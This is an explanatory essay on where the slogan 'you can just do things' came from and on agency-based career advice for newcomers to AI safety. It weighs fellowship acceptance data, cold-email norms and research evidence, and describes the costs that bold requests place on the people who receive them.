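# "You can just do things": the agency norm in AI safety career advice

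## What does "you can just do things" mean, and where did it come from?

"You can just do things" is a slogan that spread in the early 2020s through technology circles and the rationalist community, the loose group around the forum LessWrong whose members write about reasoning and the dangers of AI. People who repeat it mean that someone with an idea should act on it, for example by writing to a stranger, starting a project or publishing a result, without waiting for permission, a credential, a job or an invitation. The slogan has since become career advice for newcomers to AI safety, the research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

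People who use the slogan admire a quality they call agency, which here means the capacity to notice what one could do and to act on it without instructions. This differs from the philosophical sense of the word and is unrelated to "AI agents", the programs that carry out tasks on their own. A post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, reduces agency to a routine. According to *people overcomplicate or mythicize "agency"*, an agentic person notices that someone should do a useful thing, notices that nobody is doing it, does it, shares what they learned and starts again. The examples are small, such as spending three minutes teaching somebody what would otherwise take them three hours. Hardly anyone would object to that, but the slogan is more contentious when people apply it to jobs they aren't qualified for or to asking for a busy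 stranger's time.

### From Twitter to a billboard

Nobody knows for certain who coined the phrase. Bart Bussmann tried to trace its origin in a LessWrong post but was not very satisfied with the result, partly because Twitter's search function barely works. The idea is older than the phrase. In a 1995 interview, Steve Jobs said that people no smarter than his listener had made up everything the listener called life, and that the listener could therefore change it. The earliest use of the exact wording Bussmann found was from October 2020, when the Twitter user nosilverv recommended doing things as a remedy for feeling bad, which has little to do with permission.

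The variant "you can just do stuff" introduced the idea that people don't need permission. A March 2021 tweet added that you don't have to explain yourself or understand anything first, and in June 2022 the comedian Rodney Norman posted a short speech telling viewers that they didn't need anyone's permission and should go and be weird. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, focused on responsibility in an October 2021 blog post called "What's Stopping You?", which argued that a person who takes it upon themselves to fix something leaves the world better than if they had done nothing.

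In February 2022 a Substack writer used the full phrase as the title of a post that already made the main argument for the advice. The writer reasoned that trying something new has almost no downside and a very large possible upside, so one should book the singing lesson or email the person who seems interesting. This is hard to fault for singing lessons, since the teacher gets paid, but it is incomplete for what job-seekers call cold emails (requests or offers sent to strangers), because it ignores the burden on the recipient.

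Twitter users picked up the phrase in 2022, the same year that writers in effective altruism were urging one another to show more agency. According to Bussmann, its use rose slowly through 2023 and 2024, then jumped in December 2024, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted it and got 25,000 likes. When Bussmann wrote, someone was tweeting it about every fifteen minutes. By the following year, the phrase had spread offline. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview with Hall in the magazine Asterisk, the interviewer Jake Eaton mentions passing it on a billboard on the way to the airport in the San Francisco Bay Area.

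### Cate Hall's method

*How to be more agentic*, a January 2024 essay by Cate Hall, the Hall of that interview, describes how a person might come to live by the slogan. Hall had been a Supreme Court advocate, then the top-ranked female poker player in the world, then a co-founder of Alvea, a pandemic medicine company that took a drug to clinical trials faster than any startup before it. She had also lost years to drug addiction and started over at 37, in debt and unemployed. She now runs Astera, a private foundation that supports new technologies. In *Welcome to Useful Fictions*, the introduction to her blog, Hall writes, "My only authority for writing about agency is personal experience," so the essay is best read as one person's account of what worked.

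Hall's essay argues against the belief that some people have agency and others can't acquire it. She thinks she learned it herself, though late. As a young woman she picked a career she disliked because it was the obvious one, and she didn't ask what she hoped to accomplish until a decade later. The essay describes agency as "manifest determination to make things happen", but its argument depends more on the idea of a "real edge". Hall borrows the term from gambling and uses it for something a person is willing to do that others are not, often because it is annoying or unpleasant. She contrasts this with "eking out wins by grinding harder than everyone". In her view, edges stay available because people's aversion usually keeps them from noticing the option at all.

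Hall got the idea from poker. Professionals at the time spent nearly as many hours studying as playing, looking for tiny advantages with solvers, programs that compute mathematically strong play. Almost all of them ignored physical reads, which are what players reveal about their hands by how they sit, move or talk. Hall and two friends studied reads obsessively, and all three got results far outside the usual range. Most other professionals who heard about this replied that reads did not exist. Hall suspects they did not want to believe in reads because they would then have had to study them.

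This is thin evidence. Hall declines to describe a single read (she compares it to explaining a magic trick), she gives no figures, and three players on a good run are not many in a game with so much luck. Still, later developments support her. In the podcast episode *Stacking the odds*, Hall told Patrick McKenzie that mathematical play had come so close to the theoretical optimum that further study helped very little, while nobody had tried to make a system out of reads. Since she left the game, she said, players have begun to rely on reads too. So the edge was probably real, but it was temporary. An edge like this lasts only while other people avoid it, which is a problem for advice that Hall wants everyone to take.

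The rest of the essay consists of six practices, each of which Hall regards as a large edge that people would rather ignore.

Hall begins with asking for things, especially things that seem unreasonable. This helps with calibration, because someone whose requests always succeed does not know where the limit is and is probably aiming too low. She thinks people early in their careers should expect rejection from most of the jobs they apply for. Asking is also training for people who cannot bear a refusal, who she says should apply for a few jobs they do not expect to get, until "no" stops surprising and upsetting them. Hall herself once emailed the head of an organisation to say that she was planning to start something similar, and asked whether they would consider letting her run the existing organisation instead. She received no reply. She concedes that the recipient may have thought she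 had overstepped, but holds that this does not matter, because a similar pitch to somebody else led the two of them towards founding a new organisation together.

The reasoning is that an unlikely request can be worth making if it takes little time and could bring a large benefit. If asking takes an hour and success would be worth a thousand hours, then asking is worthwhile even with a one in five hundred chance, because the expected return is two hours for the one spent. Hall's advice to seek rejection follows from those odds, since someone who makes such requests will be turned down nearly every time, even if each was worth making. She adds that one should try not to be a jerk, but says little about how to tell when one is being a jerk.

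Hall turns next to feedback, which she thinks few people really try to get. She compares going without it to "cooking without tasting". Friends keep quiet about a person's faults because pointing them out risks the friendship, or at least an unpleasant evening, and anonymity removes that risk. Hall links to an anonymous form from her Twitter profile and receives a few comments a week. About nine in ten are either nonsense or kind, and perhaps two in more than a year seemed intended to hurt. The form is for the occasional comment that points out a real problem.

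To widen what she calls the surface area for luck, Hall meets as many people in a field as she can, including those with no obvious use for her or she for them. She started doing this to let people know she existed, since someone is always hiring or looking for a co-founder, but found that she could hardly predict which calls would be useful. Relevance is easy to judge beforehand, but usefulness depends more on the other person's enthusiasm and the breadth of their interests. If that is right, screening meetings for relevance rules out some good ones, and it is better to hold more meetings. Hall reports that nearly all her most fruitful collaborations of the previous three years came from meetings she had booked almost at random. The practice is also an edge in her sense of the term, because she told McKenzie that for most of her life she had refused to network because she disliked it. In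 July 2025 she published an essay on the subject on her blog, *Useful Fictions*, with the subtitle "You should just do things" (Hall, 2025), which changes the phrase from a permission to a duty.

Hall also advises people to assume that everything is learnable, including character traits. When someone asked her how to learn charisma, her answer was to read a few books, watch charismatic people for many hours and adopt some of their habits. She calls this boring, and thinks most people could have come up with it themselves if they didn't assume charisma was innate. The assumption that everything is learnable is useful even where it is not quite true, because people who believe a trait is fixed don't look for ordinary ways to change it.

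Hall's fifth practice is to accept the embarrassment of learning in public. Anyone who takes up a new skill is visibly bad at it for a while and doesn't know what everyone else knows. Hall calls this period the "moat of low status", a phrase she borrows from her husband, the writer Sasha Chapin. It is a moat because nobody can skip it and because it protects those who have got through it. People can hide their inexperience by working alone and asking no questions, but they learn much less that way. Hall once called a bet in a large tournament with cameras around her, when she could have folded unnoticed. She knew that people would ridicule the call even if she won, and news stories followed. She writes that the call was "in fact quite bad" and doesn't discuss whether it was worth making, but she remembers the hand fondly because it showed her that she could now stand the embarrassment.

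The last practice, and in Hall's opinion perhaps the most important, is not to work too hard. If success comes from finding edges rather than working long hours, exhaustion is counterproductive because a tired person stops finding them. Hall treats a loss of agency as one of the earliest signs of burnout. Before she knows anything is wrong, she catches herself looking for reasons an idea will not work when she would normally look for a better version of it. She goes offline at six on most evenings and allows herself no effort of any kind on Sundays. She also refuses to take instructions on how hard to work from anyone who has not burned out before.

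### Zvi Mowshowitz and Emmett Shear

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as Zvi, was among the first to recommend the essay. He is a former professional Magic: The Gathering player whose long monthly roundups have many readers in AI safety. In *Monthly Roundup #15*, Zvi (2024) endorsed all of Hall's specific advice but shifted the emphasis slightly. He thought Hall was really describing how to be effective in general, and that the principle behind it was "Focus Only on What Matters", which he calls Finkel's Law. In his view, agency means doing the work that determines the outcome, though most people imagine it means grinding through long hours.

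Zvi adds an example from Magic to the poker reads. With the card Fact or Fiction, one player divides five cards into two piles and the other chooses a pile to keep. Zvi and his testing partner saw that everyone would be playing the card and that dividing the piles well would matter a lot, so they spent a long time analysing possible splits. This work won him at least one game outright, when an opponent took the wrong pile, and that win put him into the final day of the tournament. He also cautions that people looking for big edges still need to attend to the fundamentals, a point Hall gives less emphasis.

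Zvi then admits that he does not do nearly enough of what Hall recommends. For instance, he seldom makes big requests, and when he does he "scarily often" gets what he asked for. This is only weak evidence in favour of bold asking, because somebody who asks rarely probably asks when the chances are good, and would succeed less often if he asked more. Still, by Hall's standard, such a high success rate suggests that Zvi has been asking for much less than he could.

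In January 2024, the month of Hall's essay, Zvi also passed on advice about agency from Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear's main suggestion was to "write down the dumbest plan that could possibly work". Someone who thinks they need a plan that *will* work may never begin, because no plan is guaranteed to. The dumbest possible plan is easy to find, and writing it down still makes them check that the effort could succeed. Shear also offered questions for people who are stuck: what is the stupidest, easiest thing that would make even a little progress, and what might be a good first step if the goal were possible? He would ask someone certain of failure what was going on with that. Shear called agency a complex skill. Zvi half agreed, calling it functionally complex but conceptually simple. That seems right, at least about the questions, which are easy to understand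 but hard to ask oneself when they are needed.

Zvi has continued to give similar advice in different words. In *Monthly Roundup #45*, Zvi (2026) agreed with the writer Sarah Constantin that people who plainly want to make a major change in their lives should make it without waiting to be sure. Constantin's reason is that young people have tried almost nothing yet, so they mistake their present circumstances for the way the world is. Zvi would discourage someone only for very strong reasons specific to the case. Both have in mind decisions such as changing jobs, ending a relationship or moving, where most of the risk falls on the person who decides.

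### Hall's later definition, and the book

By the time of the Asterisk interview, Hall had redefined agency as the capacity both to notice the "degrees of freedom" in one's life and to act on them. Her 2024 essay had put determination first. Including noticing fits her theory of edges better, since in that theory people miss chances mainly because they don't see them. The slogan, by contrast, is only about acting. To train herself to notice, Hall stuck notes around her apartment with the question "Is there a better way to do this?" She told McKenzie that anyone who earnestly asks it ten times a day is most of the way to agency.

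The new definition also separates agency from ambition. Someone with a great deal of agency may have little interest in money or rank and use it in their friendships or spiritual life instead, and a very successful person may have hardly any agency. Hall says the latter was true of her until she was about thirty. She had a law degree from Yale, a judicial clerkship and a string of prestigious jobs, and she had followed that path with excellence and endurance but had never decided on it. Her concern is freedom, and she doubts that copying a startup founder's habits is an exercise of it. Clara Collier, the other interviewer, proposed that agency is doing what one would do after full reflection, and Hall accepted this. The standard is demanding, because a person can send fifty bold emails and still fall short of it if the goal behind them was someone else's.

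When asked how people gain agency, Hall named three reliable triggers: psychedelic drugs, desperation and spending time with people who already have it. All three had worked on her. LSD led her to leave her legal career, addiction eventually forced her to act, and at Alvea she watched colleagues who questioned everything. She hopes a book can be a fourth trigger. Her history suggests that a person's agency can change, but apart from the notes on her walls, it is weaker evidence that written advice will change it.

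The book grew out of the essay. Hall recalls in *Writing a book is a labor of love* that she had fewer than ten Substack followers when she posted the essay, that it drew hundreds of thousands of reads, and that two editors then approached her. She attributes the demand to a feeling of lost economic, political and technological control. She guessed more specifically to Asterisk that as AI makes intelligence easy to get, people look for another quality to rely on. The publisher paid a $100,000 advance, of which $51,000 went to a publicity firm, and Hall expected to lose money on the project. Chapin wrote most of the first drafts from her outlines, and she rewrote between a twentieth and nearly all of each draft.

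Hall had "really mixed feelings" about calling the book *You Can Just Do Things*. Chapin and her editor liked the title, and a familiar phrase helps to sell a book. But she told Asterisk that people also say it after they have done something antisocial, and she did not know whether she could fully reclaim it. By then, people were using the phrase sarcastically. When the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to turn the tax authority on left-wing groups, Zvi (2025), in *Monthly Roundup #36*, remarked that he had thought this was illegal, "but I guess it's 2025, you can just do things". The joke works because the slogan doesn't distinguish between permission that people wait for but nobody requires and rules that protect someone else.

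Harper Business published *You Can Just Do Things* on 21 July 2026. The news site Semafor, which had recommended Hall's writing two years earlier, announced the book on 23 July. NetGalley's description of it is brasher than anything in the essay. In that description, Hall advises readers to take every shortcut available and to be ready to turn up where they do not belong, apply for jobs they are not qualified for and call people who are not expecting it. It describes the so-called rules of success as merely "productivity guidelines for low-agency people".

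## What does the advice tell people who want to work on AI safety, and does it work?

A common way into AI safety is a fellowship, a selective and usually paid programme in which newcomers spend some months doing research under a mentor. The best known is MATS, whose mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent research groups. People want fellowships partly because they lead to jobs. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between a quarter and a half of past fellows in Anthropic's programme got a full-time offer from the company.

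Far more people apply to AI safety programmes than the programmes can take. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted a third of applicants. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. Competition has also increased outside AI safety. The Argument cites an estimate by the recruiting company Greenhouse that applications per open job tripled between 2021 and 2024.

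The growth has been uneven, though. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 applicants for summer 2025, 1,296 for the following winter, and then 2,210. Some of the last increase may come from a new procedure that makes a first application less work, because people choose particular mentors only after passing two earlier stages. MATS has also increased its places, from 98 in its *Summer 2025* programme to 120 a year later, and moved to three rounds a year, but it still turns away more than nine in ten applicants.

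Applying also takes time. One person who applied for the winter 2026 round published their hours in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). The MATS application took 22 hours: four for the general form, thirteen for applications to particular mentors, two for a coding test and three for a work test. MATS rejected the applicant, who had heard that 8% of people got in. At that rate, 22 hours of applying yields an average of 32 hours of paid, mentored research, if a ten-week fellowship comes to 400 hours. That is a fair trade even before counting any job that follows. But someone who applies to five such programmes at the same odds has about a two in three chance of being rejected by all five.

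### Stop applying, or make something small

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, posted on LessWrong on 23 November 2025, recommends a complete change of strategy to people who have been struggling to get a position, have short timelines (they expect transformative AI within a few years), can motivate themselves, and have enough money to fall back on. Its writer had begun a full-time move into AI safety that March and spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, which they found discouraging.

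The writer argues that repeated applications make a person better at looking competent, but not necessarily more competent, and that someone who believes little time is left should want to have an effect now. The writer adds that this focus helped with feeling like an impostor, because "could this work" is easier to live with than "how does this look".

The writer proposes three steps in place of applications. First, the reader chooses the risk scenario they would most like to prevent and the one to three interventions that seem most likely to prevent it. Next, they find out who is already working on those interventions. Then they contact these people and offer something specific they could do immediately, or ask what they need to know before they can make an offer. If nobody is working on the problem, they might start their own project. This is close to Hall's advice to ask for things, except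 that the reader asks a stranger to accept help. The help can be as small as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website.

Readers found choosing an intervention the hardest part. One had spent a long time calculating which scenario mattered most before noticing that not specialising was doing more damage than a wrong choice would have. That reader suggested listing five options and throwing dice. The writer had taken about two months to choose an intervention, an international agreement setting red lines for AI.

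The advice is more moderate than the title. In the comments, the writer says that anyone with good reason to expect to be accepted should still apply, and that people who do good work as volunteers are more likely to be hired or funded later. Much of the advice is therefore about how to get a job, by doing a period of unpaid work instead of filling out an application form.

Joe Rogero gives gentler advice in "We do not live by course alone", posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 March 2026. Rogero works in communications at MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, and helps teach courses at BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers. People on advising calls often ask which course to take next, and Rogero usually answers, "None; go do stuff instead." Rogero tells them to apply to MATS if it seems a good fit, then start on something else immediately. They should pick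 a narrow topic that suits them, set a deadline in weeks rather than months, and finish something. The result may not be good, but they will have had practice and can cite it in their next application.

Rogero's example is a short policy memo on how civil society groups could help enforce the EU AI Act with open-source intelligence (evidence gathered from public sources). The memo applies methods already used to monitor nuclear proliferation to AI development, and it took about a month of part-time work. The example shows how small a useful project can be, but the author wrote the memo as the final project of an AI safety course, so it is weak evidence for skipping further courses. A course can provide a deadline and a reader, which people working alone have to arrange for themselves.

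Similar advice was around before the field became so crowded. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) urged newcomers to "have agency". He argued that when nobody is doing something good, it is usually only because nobody has got around to it. A friend of his had worked at four leading alignment organisations, each time in a job that did not exist until she wrote to suggest that they hire someone with her skills. Ngo made an exception for outreach and political advocacy, where overconfident amateurs could do harm.

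By 2026, fellowships were giving this advice in their rejection letters. The LessWrong post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) analyses letters that a rejected applicant collected from more than twenty organisations. One of the most common suggestions was to publish work or do it in public. Nearly half of the letters also recommended BlueDot, so a rejected applicant may be told both to make something and to take another course. A machine learning training programme rejected one reader of the post partly for having so few projects online and suggested they add some, though they had applied to learn how to do such projects.

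### Writing to strangers

Offers of help and requests for comments on a finished project usually begin with a cold email. Speakers and experienced researchers at EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, get more of these emails than they have time for. They have to estimate from a few lines how much good a conversation would do, so a useful message includes only the information they need for that estimate.

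In practice this means that senders say who they are, what they have done, what they want and why the recipient in particular can help. A final-year student might say that they have replicated a named paper, link to the write-up, explain that they are planning a larger project based on the recipient's research, and ask which of two methods to use. A software engineer with no research experience can describe a system they built at work, how much faster it made things, and the stage at which employers keep rejecting them. Listing achievements can feel like bragging, but the recipient needs them to choose between requests. A sender who feels awkward can apologise for being direct and list them anyway.

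Offers of help need more preparation than requests for advice. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* tells people to assume the recipient has no time for their opinions, and to do the thinking before writing. A busy person can accept "I found six broken links in your guide, and here are the replacements" in a minute, whereas "Let me know if I can help" leaves them to invent a task, explain it and check the result.

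A well-written message takes little effort to decline, and the benefit is occasionally large. An undergraduate at her first EA Global wrote to an expert on covid and China, and on the expert's advice applied to study in Taiwan instead of China. China then stayed closed. But people at EA Global expect messages from strangers, and the organisers encourage them. There is no such invitation to email a researcher at work. One reader of the LessWrong post recommends the direct route but warns that few cold messages succeed, and that even a successful one brings no stipend, fixed structure or group of peers.

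### Money, gatekeepers and the case for waiting

The financial condition drew the most discussion. One reader had seen people pressed to leave jobs or degrees, and made to feel uncommitted if they refused, even though leaving would have put their whole family in difficulty. Another thought that being able to survive for a while was too low a standard. This reader argued that almost everyone needs savings that would last at least six months longer than they plan to rely on them, and preferably a year, because people who are worried about money think badly. The same reader would not want anyone to try this as their first job.

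The writer replied that applicants already spend many unpaid hours on applications and could spend them on a project instead. That is a good answer for someone who spends ten hours a week on applications, but it does not show that anyone should give up a salary. One defender of unpaid work had done it full-time for five years without a salary and had used up most of their savings. The post itself recommends the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap room and board to people working on such projects.

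Two of the four conditions can also conflict. Someone with short timelines and no savings might need several years to build up enough savings to live on, and if they are right about AI, it may be too late by then. They would probably do better to keep a job and spend four to eight hours a week on projects, as several readers suggested. This is slower, but it doesn't rely on their timelines being right, and it lets them find out whether they like the work before they depend on it.

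The objection about gatekeepers is more hostile. A reader of Rogero's post who had worked in the technology industry for 22 years called it self-help, and argued that a few organisations control the field's money and decide what counts as a contribution, so they will dismiss an outsider's work however good it is. Rogero answered that many good people had made changes by working in their own time, with some slack and a lot of luck, and that Rogero had once taken direction from a high-school dropout. The reader then asked for one example of someone who had changed the field's direction without a connection to any of its companies, courses or well-known people.

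The reader's test is nearly impossible to pass, because anyone whose work succeeds soon makes connections. The weaker claim, that connections help, has some support. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. MATS makes offers to the applicants mentors rank highest. Mentors may be favouring insiders, or applicants with such referees may simply be better prepared. Either way, the figures suggest that an outsider should try to work with somebody in the field, as the LessWrong post recommends, and that a project nobody in the field has seen may not help them much.

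Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier given nearly the opposite advice. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, he wrote that rushing into a job that was a mediocre fit was bad, and that it was better, if necessary, to stay out of AI-related jobs while building skills and waiting for a great fit. He expected most people to do the most good through a full-time job, because people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else, and he warned against treating the moment as a "time to be a hero".

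Much of this disagreement is about when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within about fifteen years at "more than 10%", which makes a few years of preparation easy to justify. Someone who expects it in three years gets little from a skill that takes four to learn. Spending a month on a memo is compatible with either view, since it also builds skills and helps people find out what work suits them. The advice conflicts with Karnofsky's mainly where it asks people to leave a job or a degree.

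### Does it work?

Most of the field's own evidence is stories from people for whom the advice worked. Ngo's friend is one example. Another comes from plex, who encouraged the LessWrong post and once handed an organisation, Alignment Ecosystem Development, to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. According to plex, Robertson has improved it far more than plex would have.

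Such stories show that the approach can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Suppose a hundred people write to organisations offering help, and five end up with jobs. Those five will tell their stories, and their colleagues will repeat them. Most of the other ninety-five go back to what they were doing, and few write about it. A newcomer who reads the five stories can't tell whether the odds were one in twenty or one in two. Nor can they tell whether the five would have found jobs anyway, since capable, well-organised people tend to do well by either route.

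The LessWrong post is not yet a success story, because its writer had prioritized applications for about seven months from March and so had followed their own advice for only a month or two by late November. They do not say how many people they wrote to or how many replied. A reader who had been trying the same approach for a few months thought it was going well, but wanted to see whether a first paper got published before drawing conclusions.

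Another newcomer wrote about trying to enter the field while she still had no position or collaborators and was not sure she was doing anything useful. She had worked on products at large technology companies and had no technical training in AI. She applied for jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation FAR.AI, and for two fellowships, and got none of them. She thought the applications had still helped, because each had made her state her ideas more clearly. She then treated her ideas as self-directed research and published them. Her existing readers encouraged her but never argued with her. Strangers in AI communities did argue, and she found their criticism much more useful.

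MATS's selection data are better evidence in one respect, because they include people who failed, and they support Rogero on courses. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of involvement in AI safety each applicant listed, such as courses, research programmes and organisations. Given a random applicant whom mentors ranked and another whom they did not, the count identifies the ranked one about 52% or 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper proposed asking instead what applicants had built, published or contributed. MATS (2026), which summarises the whole analysis, calls publication record the most consistent signal across rounds, although nothing in an application predicted performance strongly in every round.

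The data also partly support the complaint that applications reward the wrong skill. Over three rounds, coding test scores predicted who got in but barely predicted mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything measured at the application stage together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round. MATS could check this only for people it had accepted, who are more alike than the full applicant pool, so the test may be more informative than these results suggest. Still, a rejection is weak evidence that someone would be bad at research.

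Figures from two programmes are hard to reconcile with the idea that applying again is pointless. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of those who had not. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two of its projects in autumn 2025 and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. These gaps probably overstate how much another application helps, because persistent applicants are probably stronger to begin with and those who try MATS again may have done something in between. *Always think never apply*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who make the mistake of spending years on independent projects and little courses because they are afraid to apply for anything.

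Two experiments from outside the field test parts of the advice more directly. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (2008) had people predict how many strangers they would need to approach to get a favour, then go and ask. Participants who needed five completed questionnaires expected to ask about twenty people but needed to ask only about ten. In further studies, Flynn and Lake traced the error to people thinking about how much trouble their request will cause and overlooking how uncomfortable it is to refuse.

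This supports Hall's view that people ask for too little, but it is a poor guide to cold email because ignoring an email is easier than saying no to someone's face. The favours were also small, and a stranger who will spend a few minutes on a questionnaire may not agree to supervise a research project. Nor did the strangers in the experiment have many similar requests waiting for them.

The other experiment tested whether initiative can be taught. *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa* (Campos, Frese, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) randomly divided 1,500 owners of very small businesses in Togo into three equal groups. One group received conventional business training, one received training in personal initiative, and one received neither. The initiative training taught owners to look for opportunities, set their own goals and keep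 going after setbacks. Over the following two years, it raised profits by about 30% relative to the group with no training. The conventional course raised them by about 11%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Random assignment removes the selection effect that makes the anecdotes unreliable, so this is good evidence that initiative is partly a skill and that learning it can help. But the owners had classes and visits from trainers, which is much more support than a blog post provides. They also already had businesses and could see within weeks whether a new product sold, while newcomers to AI safety often have no comparable measure of whether their work is good. And newcomers who all take the initiative at once are mostly writing to the same small group of researchers, whereas a shop owner with a new idea can look for new customers.

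## Does the advice produce weak projects and use up other people's time?

When newcomers all write to the same few researchers, each is less likely to get an answer. Someone who had given this advice noticed a version of the problem in her own behaviour as early as 2022.

### An enthusiast has second thoughts

In 2022 a student in Britain who was finishing school published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about seven ways she had found "to become unstoppably agentic". She wrote that nearly all the best things in her past year had come from asking for them. When studying alone for her final exams went badly, she contacted a stranger in effective altruism, who talked it through with her and let her send him her daily plans. At sixteen she had written to tens of strangers asking for work experience, and ended up at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

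Much of her list resembles what Hall published two years later, but she took some of it further. She made a game of rejection in which two people record every refusal in a shared document, and whoever has the most by an agreed date wins a prize. She also told readers to seek forgiveness rather than permission, though only from institutions such as schools, not from individuals.

That September she published a second post that took back part of the first. She still thought that most people ask for too little, and she meant her warnings for a minority. Her main worry was about social agency, which means getting what one wants by making bold requests of other people rather than doing the work oneself. She took the term from a comment by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism. Her first post had mostly encouraged social agency, and she thought it had made her worse at doing things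 herself. When she had a problem, she would think about who could help before she thought about how to solve it. When the chain came off her bicycle, she let a man on the street put it back and hardly considered doing it herself.

She also thought people in effective altruism had begun to admire agency so much that they were inviting Goodharting, which is pursuing the visible sign of a good thing until the sign no longer tracks it. Studying hard in one's room doesn't look agentic in the way that founding a start-up or sending an absurd number of cold emails does, even when studying is the best thing a particular person could do. Her own rejection game has this weakness, although she did not mention it. Refusals are a reasonable sign that someone is aiming high enough, but the quickest way to win the prize is to send careless requests to people who were never going to agree.

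The first post had assumed that asking is harmless because the other person can say no. The student had picked up some of this attitude at a summer programme where people yelled "AGENCY!" whenever someone did something bold, and she later used the memory to silence her doubts about overstepping. Then somebody told her she was terrible at guess culture, the habit of working out whether a request is welcome before making it. When she polled her friends, the close ones liked her directness, but someone who knew her less well admitted that it was sometimes hard to refuse her. Flynn and Lake's finding about the discomfort of refusing is encouraging for the person asking, but it also suggests that some people who agreed would have preferred to refuse.

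She had treated senior people's time as a free market, asking for as much as she liked on the assumption that anyone who thought it a bad use of an hour would decline. A commenter explained that this fails partly because recipients can't tell whether the sender has asked nobody else or nine other people, so they may give up time that the sender barely needs. Senders can fix this by saying how many people they have asked, and the commenter had been glad to get a message that did so the night before.

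Seeking forgiveness had mixed results for her. Before an important exam she stayed away from school for five weeks, including a holiday, while her mother told the school she was ill. The time at home helped her result and she did not regret it, but she believed her teachers felt betrayed, and school was much less pleasant when she went back.

Cotton-Barratt had downvoted the first post when it came out, though he thanked her for writing it. He disliked the message that "the things you need are in other people's gift". He agreed that many people put themselves forward less than would be best for everyone, and thought that bringing them up to that level would clearly help. But he feared that beyond that level, people would compete to be the most domineering, and conscientious newcomers who noticed the harm would decide that the movement was not for them. He also expected the post to put off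 the readers who most needed it and excite those who most needed the opposite advice.

One commenter in the same discussion guessed that, if everyone behaved alike, people should ask friends, colleagues and acquaintances for help a few times a week and senior strangers a few times a year, where "a few" meant 3 to 15, or possibly up to 30. Even rough guesses like these are more useful than telling everyone to ask more, because shy and pushy readers can compare themselves with the same figures and reach different conclusions.

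### What a message costs

Suppose a researcher sets aside 300 minutes a week for messages from strangers, and needs one minute to screen each message and fifteen to write a full reply. If 20 messages arrive, screening takes 20 minutes and leaves enough time for 18 replies. If 200 arrive, screening takes 200 minutes and leaves enough time for only 6. The researcher spends the same amount of time but helps a third as many people. A sender's chance of a reply falls from 90% to 3%, and it reaches zero at 300 messages because screening takes all the available time.

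None of these senders has done anything unreasonable. Each message takes a minute, and only about one reply is displaced for every fifteen extra messages. The people who miss out are other senders, whom the person writing never sees. Under her first post, the student had wondered whether people would become less willing to say yes if everyone asked more readily.

More messages are not always worse. Six replies to the best of 200 may do more good than 18 replies to almost everyone in a small group, if a minute is enough to recognise the best. Clear, specific messages make that easier. The researcher could also open only the first 20 and still send 18 replies, but would miss anything good in the other 180.

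The time recipients spend screening doesn't defeat Hall's case for unlikely requests either. Even if only one request in five hundred succeeds, recipients would spend only a little over eight hours screening for each success, which is small beside a gain of a thousand hours. The net gain is smaller when the successful person takes a place that somebody else would otherwise have had. If five hundred people write to ask for the same job, the winner's gain is largely another candidate's loss, and people still spend all those hours writing and reading the requests.

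### Who takes the advice

Hall accepts more of this criticism than the publicity for her book suggests. She doubts that copying a tech founder is real agency, and she told Asterisk that AI safety has its own scripts. These look radical from outside the field but are normal within it, so people can follow them while believing they are being original. She did not mean this as an indictment of the field. Still, starting a public project is arguably such a script once fellowships recommend it in their rejection letters.

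She also worries that the most agentic people are often the worst people. She thinks this is because people who see others in transactional terms never learned the social rules that restrain everyone else. The writer Sophie Haigney made a similar criticism in a New York Times essay of 1 April 2026, "All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be 'High-Agency'". In the interview *Agency, Agency, Agency*, Haigney found it odd that people promote agency without connecting it to any values, and pointed out that dictators have plenty of it.

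Hall's reply, *Agency is for sociopaths* (2026), opens with a parody in which someone stays physically weak for fear of looking like a bodybuilder. Hall regards agency as a morally neutral tool, like strength or intelligence. She argues that bad people often have it because they care little about the welfare or opinions of others and so feel less pressure to conform. If decent people avoid agency because of this association, they leave it to bad people. She thinks writing about agency won't change what ruthless people do but can persuade well-meaning bystanders to act. In her view, the average New York Times reader already cares enough about the collective good and mainly lacks the willingness to go beyond standard, ineffective ways of serving it.

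Hall is probably right that a self-help book won't make a ruthless person more ruthless. But her argument covers only two kinds of people: the ruthless, whom advice does not affect, and the well-meaning, who do too little. The student of 2022 fits neither group. She meant well, but encouragement to be bold had taught her to ignore discomfort that was protecting other people. If Cotton-Barratt is right about who finds the advice exciting, there may be quite a few readers like her.

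### Are the projects any good?

Some projects are weak because they repeat existing work. Another commenter on the student's first post gave an example of too much agency: starting a big project without checking whether somebody has already done it. Checking takes an afternoon at most.

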